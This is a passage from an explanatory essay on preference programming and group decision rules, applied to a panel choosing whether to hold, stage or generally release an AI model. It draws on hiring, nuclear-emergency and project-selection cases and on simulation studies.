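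In a safety review, trimming the highest and lowest scores can make the remaining range much more likely to miss the true score. If four raters' errors are independent and equally likely to be too high or too low, the full range misses the true score 12.5% of the time and the trimmed range misses it 62.5% of the time. With eight raters, the figures are 0.8% and 7%. Trimming can also remove the score of the only rater who has noticed a danger. In Pape's recruitment case, discussion several times showed that a lone extreme score was justified.

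A release panel should keep extreme scores and ask every rater for reasons that others can check. This takes time, and a rater with a sound hunch but no evidence may give in.

### Choosing the rule before the scores

Members can also manipulate the choice of rule. In the running example, once the scores are known, members who favor hold have a reason to argue for choosing the option with the highest best case. A security team would be unlikely to choose such an optimistic rule in advance. The panel should therefore agree on its decision rule, tolerance, deadline and default before anyone scores, when members will find it harder to tell which option those choices will help.

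Raters who know the rule can work out how to exploit it. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) notes that people may have less incentive to misreport if they don't know the voting rule or one another's preferences. But if the panel hid the rule, raters would find it hard to trust that nobody chose it to produce a particular result. The panel can instead publish the rule and keep the scores secret until every rater has submitted theirs.

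A rule chosen early may also turn out to be unsuitable. For instance, someone may later propose a narrower release, and adding it may switch the regret rule's result from one older option to another. The panel can allow itself to change the rule if it records the reason and which option it would have selected under each rule.

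## What past uses and simulations show

A panel needs a decision rule only if more than one option remains after it compares their score ranges. Published cases and simulations suggest that the number remaining depends largely on how many options the panel starts with and how much they differ.

### Forty applicants in an hour

Pape tested the method in the summer of 2015 at Ennovators, an e-commerce company with about 100 staff in London that was hiring a pricing analyst. The panel was the head of e-commerce, a marketing manager and a pricing analyst. They agreed on five criteria and described in words what scores of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 meant on each. They set exact weights by swing weighting and left only the scores open. Pricing experience had the largest weight, 29%, and self-motivation the smallest, 12%.

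The company received 87 applications. Its HR staff removed 47, for example because the applicant had no degree or had sent no proper cover letter, and each panel member scored the other 40 alone. The panel then had an hour to choose ten people to interview. With 40 candidates and five criteria, there were 200 scores, so the panel would have had 18 seconds to settle each one. Software identified the candidates who were certain to make or miss the top ten, whatever scores the panel agreed on within its ranges. It used the Value of Agreement to suggest whom to discuss next. A decision analyst ran the session, and the panel followed every suggestion.

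Nine of the ten candidates came to an interview. The members updated their scores and used the software again, this time without the analyst, to choose three finalists. They compared the finalists without the software because they needed a full ranking in case their first choice turned the job down.

The panel members were confident that they had offered the job to the best candidate. They thought the method took considerably more time but should lead to better and more transparent decisions. Nobody checked whether a simpler method would have picked the same person, and Pape was reporting on his own method. The case is good evidence that ranges can make a long list manageable, but not that they lead to better hires.

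### What averaging would have missed

Averaging the scores would have been quicker, but the panel members thought it would have been the wrong method. Several times, one member had given an extreme score because of something the others had missed, such as an important detail buried in a CV. During the discussion, the others moved close to that score.

Suppose two members give a candidate 30 and 35 for analytics software, and the third gives 90 after recognizing an advanced program on the CV. The median is 35, which is 55 points too low if the third member is right. This criterion had a weight of 21%, so the candidate's total would be almost 12 points too low, which could easily keep them from getting an interview.

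Ranges include the extreme score, but they can still miss the score that raters agree on after discussion. The three raters realized only when they discussed one candidate that the person's personality was a very poor fit for the company, and they agreed on a score below all three of their original ones. This change could have invalidated earlier dominance results, so the analysis had to start again from the full list of candidates, with the agreed score in place of the three originals.

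A release panel can restart in the same way until the model is released. But the hiring panel found its mistake only because it discussed that candidate. The method saves time by leaving some options undiscussed, so a shared error about one of them may go unnoticed. A panel with only three options should use some of the time it saves to look for such errors in the option it is about to eliminate.

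### Why long lists shrink quickly

An option with more rivals has more chances of being eliminated. If each rival independently had a 10% chance of dominating an option, two rivals would eliminate it 19% of the time and 39 rivals would eliminate it 98% of the time. Real lists shrink less than this because the losses may be concentrated among weak options that many rivals dominate, leaving strong options undominated.

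Pape's simulations with exact weights show the same tendency. When the simulated group had wide score ranges and discussed options in random order, it had to agree on about five of 25 options, or about six of 100, before it could identify the best one. It didn't need to agree on the others because the ranges and any orderings shared by all the raters gave enough information about them.

Doubling the average width of the score ranges from 12.5 to 25 points raised the number of options the group had to discuss by 66%, even when the group used the Value of Agreement to choose them. The ranges in the running example average about 16 points wide.

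Similarity between options mattered more. Pape also simulated groups choosing which projects to fund within a budget. In one version, the best projects offered up to ten times as much value for money as the worst, and in another only 2.5 times as much. Groups had to discuss about twice as many projects in the version with the smaller differences.

### How often a decision rule finds the best option

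Sarabando and Dias (2009), in *Multiattribute Choice With Ordinal Information*, tested decision rules for a group that knows the exact scores but can only rank the weights. They simulated 5,000 random problems for each of 15 combinations of 5 to 50 options and 5 to 15 criteria. In each problem they drew true weights, gave the decision rule only the ranking of those weights, and checked whether it still found the best option.

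| Rule | Found the best option |
|---|---|
| Highest total under the average of all weights that fit the ranking | 81% |
| Highest worst-case total | 67% |
| Smallest maximum regret | 64% |
| Highest midpoint of the range of totals | 63% |

The simulation favored the rule based on average weights because it drew the true weights evenly from all those that fit the ranking, which made their average a very good guess. A real panel's weights may be far from that average. In the running example, suppose the panel ranks misuse safety first, misalignment safety second and user benefit third. The average weights are then about 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11, and with midpoint scores, hold beats staged release by about 9 points. But the panel has already agreed that user benefit should have a weight of at least 0.20. The average of the weights within the panel's limits is about 0.41, 0.31 and 0.28, which puts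 staged release ahead by about 5 points. A panel that wants to use average weights should therefore average over the weights that fit everything it has agreed on, not just the ranking.

The other three rules did worse as the number of options grew. The midpoint rule was the best of these three with five criteria but the worst with 10 or 15, so its low average may matter less for a short scorecard.

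The average weights were also useful for making a shortlist. The two highest-scoring options included the true best about 90% of the time, and the top three included it about 95% of the time. A shortlist of three doesn't help a release review with only three options, because it rules none of them out.

Sarabando and Dias also tried a looser elimination rule, which dropped option B if option A could outscore it by more than 10 points but B could never outscore A by more than 10. The rule removed more than three-quarters of the options in almost every case, and it kept the best option more than 90% of the time for all but one problem size. In rare cases it removed every option, because A could eliminate B, B could eliminate C, and C could eliminate A.

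In the running example, this test removes the hold option if the scores settle at their midpoints, but not with the original ranges. Salo and Hämäläinen advise groups to use only dominance to eliminate options while their ranges are still wide. A looser test might discard an option that would rank first once the group narrowed its ranges. That advice seems right for a safety review, where even a 5% chance of discarding the best option may be too high.

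### How much value a wrong choice loses

Judging a rule by whether it finds the best option is strict, because picking an option half a point below the best counts as a failure even though the panel loses almost nothing. Simulations can instead measure a rule's average regret, which is the value lost by not picking the best option.

Salo and Hämäläinen (2001), in *Preference Ratios in Multiattribute Evaluation (PRIME)*, presented an extensive simulation study of a method in which people compare differences in value and can answer with ranges. In later reviews, they conclude that rules based on central values tend to lose the least value. This can be consistent with the midpoint rule's low success rate in Sarabando and Dias's study, because a rule can often miss the best option and still choose one nearly as good. The ranges also had different shapes, and a ranking of the weights doesn't place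 the true weights near the middle of their ranges.

Salo and Hämäläinen themselves found a weakness in this kind of simulation. It starts with the true ratio r between two weights and creates a range by dividing and multiplying r by the same number Δ:

r/Δ to rΔ

If the true ratio is 2 and Δ is 1.5, the range is 1.33 to 3. Multiplying the two ends gives 4, and the square root of 4 is 2, so anyone who knew how the simulation worked could recover the true ratio exactly. Salo and Hämäläinen think this symmetry may explain why rules that use the middle of a range did better than rules that use its ends. They add that the result depends on other assumptions, such as the options' scores being uncorrelated.

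Raters don't know the true value when they set their ranges, so their midpoints can all miss in the same direction. In the study of laboratory skills, for example, all three groups' median forecasts were too high. A panel can still use midpoints as a convenient summary, but the simulations give little reason to trust them when raters may share errors.

### Uses in public decisions

Analysts have used preference programming for a wide range of public decisions, but published summaries cover the methods in more detail than the results. Salo and Hämäläinen list studies of energy policy, traffic management, nuclear emergencies, building technology and research funding. They also call for more reflective case studies and for evidence on how groups can best use the methods.

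In the nuclear exercise on protecting the milk supply, ranges left a single option only when the analysts kept the scores exact. Salo and Hämäläinen, citing the traffic study, say that a group left with several options can settle on one by informal negotiation instead of a decision rule. They also suggest comparing the recommendations of several decision rules to prompt discussion in a workshop.

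Some applications started from rankings instead of numbers. In one, Scandinavian research managers used workshops to set priorities for an international research program. In another, two groups, representing clients and a utility, helped prioritize risk management measures. Punkka explains how a group like this can make a joint statement even when its members disagree. Each member names the two options they think are best on a criterion, and the group states only that the top two are among those named. If three raters name A and B, A and C, and B and C, they rule out every other option from the top two without ranking those three. If their lists don't overlap, the statement covers six options and may be too weak to eliminate any.

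*Negotiation of International Oil Tanker Standards* (1980) describes how analysts helped a US team prepare for an international conference on tanker safety and pollution. The team had little time, and opinions on the proposed measures differed considerably, so the analysts built a model that included the views of many of the countries involved. Salo and Hämäläinen later re-analyzed the case to illustrate PRIME. Such a re-analysis can show that a method works on realistic data, but not whether ranges would have helped the negotiators reach a better agreement.

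### Choosing who gets early access

Infrastructure agencies often have to choose many projects at once, and ranges can settle part of that decision. Tervonen, Liesiö and Salo (2017), in *Modeling project preferences in multiattribute portfolio decision analysis*, illustrate their method with a real choice of maintenance projects. The agency should select core projects, which belong to every potentially optimal set, and reject exterior projects, which belong to none. Only borderline projects, which belong to only some of the sets, need more discussion.

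A staged release involves a similar choice, because the developer has to decide which organizations to let in first. Suppose four organizations apply for two places, and the panel can't agree on how to weigh their own security against the public benefit of their work:

| Applicant | Security | Public benefit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 65 | 65 | Core |
| B | 70 | 20 | Borderline |
| C | 20 | 70 | Borderline |
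| D | 10 | 10 | Exterior |

Applicant A is among the top two under any weights, although it doesn't dominate B or C. The panel can therefore admit A, turn down D and spend its time on B and C. With hundreds of applicants, a developer would be in much the same position as Pape's hiring panel, and preference programming may be most useful to a release in that case. The developer would still need a minimum standard for security.

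Tervonen and colleagues' main contribution is a way to infer the weights from such choices. If the panel picks B over C, that implies a weight of at least 0.5 for security. The panel can compare this with what its members said when they set the weights directly. A mismatch might mean that they chose B for a reason missing from the scorecard. Tervonen and colleagues acknowledge that people's choices of projects may not reveal their real priorities, so the panel should treat the implied weight as a prompt for discussion.

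### When there are only three options

The method is harder to justify for the main decision in a release review, because a review that starts with three options doesn't need a shortlist. Salo and Hämäläinen suggest using preference programming to cut a long list to a manageable few before a more detailed analysis. Pape developed his measure for problems with many options and little time, such as hiring, credit approvals and research funding.

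Release options also tend to trade one criterion for another. Sarabando and Dias drew each score independently, so an option that was strong on one criterion was no more likely to be weak on the next. If two options have independent random scores on three criteria, the chance that one of them is better on all three is

2 × (1/2)³ = 25%

Wider access to a model usually raises user benefit and lowers safety from misuse, so one release option will rarely beat another on every criterion. The panel then depends on limits on the criterion weights to eliminate options, as it did with general release. Simulations with random scores probably make elimination look easier than it would be in a release review.

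However, the panel may only need to rule out general release. Both remaining options keep the model from the general public for now, so the developer can plan on that basis and start testing how it would vet organizations. If the panel later chooses to hold the model, the developer will have wasted some of that work but won't have exposed anyone to the model.

The panel can also report each option's possible ranks. Punkka recommends these for screening because, unlike the results of many decision rules, they don't change when an analyst rescales the scores and adjusts the weights to match. In the running example, staged release always ranks first or second, general release second or third, and hold anywhere from first to third. A decision maker who mainly wants to avoid the worst of the three options can therefore choose staged release without waiting for the raters to settle whether it beats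 hold. But ranks don't measure the gaps between options, so staged release could still be far behind hold.

How useful it is to eliminate an option depends on whether anyone wanted it. Ruling out inaction after a nuclear accident may have mostly confirmed what the participants already believed. If the product team had been pressing for general release, ruling it out would settle a dispute. The panel can find out by asking each rater which option they prefer, after they have submitted their scores but before anyone runs the test.

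Drug approval would be a closer comparison than hiring or road maintenance, because drug regulators also weigh benefits to users against harms that testing may have missed, often choosing among only a few options. But patients choose to take a drug, whereas many people whom a misused model could harm would never have used it.
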